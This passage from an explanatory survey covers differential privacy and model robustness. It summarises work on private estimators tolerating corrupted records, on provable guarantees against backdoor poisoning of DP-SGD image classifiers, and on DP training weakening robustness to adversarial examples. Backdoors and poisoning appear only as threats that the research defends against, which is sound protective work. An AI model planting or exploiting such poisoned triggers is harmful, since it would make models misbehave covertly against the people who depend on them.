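The conversion also works in reverse, since a private estimator is already robust to about 1/ε corrupted records. Asi and his co-authors conclude that, for problems with few dimensions, the best error under ε-privacy matches, up to logarithmic factors, the best error possible when an adversary corrupts about 1/ε records. When the number of dimensions d is large, the two errors can differ by a factor of about d. The conversion preserves accuracy, but the private version may take far too long to compute.

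Central privacy can also give formal guarantees against backdoors, which are poisoned training examples that make a model misbehave when an input contains a trigger. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives guarantees that cover both the poisoned examples and the altered inputs, and tests them on image classifiers trained with DP-SGD.

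### Altered inputs

"Robustness" can also mean that a finished model stays accurate when someone makes small, carefully chosen changes to its inputs (adversarial examples). Private training seems to reduce this kind of robustness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that models trained with DP-SGD tend to be less robust than the same models trained without privacy, because clipping and noise slow training and leave less smooth boundaries between classes. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, with an error bound for small networks under attack that grows with the privacy noise. Both results are for central DP-SGD, and local training adds far more noise at the same ε. The usual remedy, training on adversarial examples, can make individual data points more influential. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*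 cites a test of six defences against adversarial examples, all of which made it easier to tell whether a person's data was in the training set.
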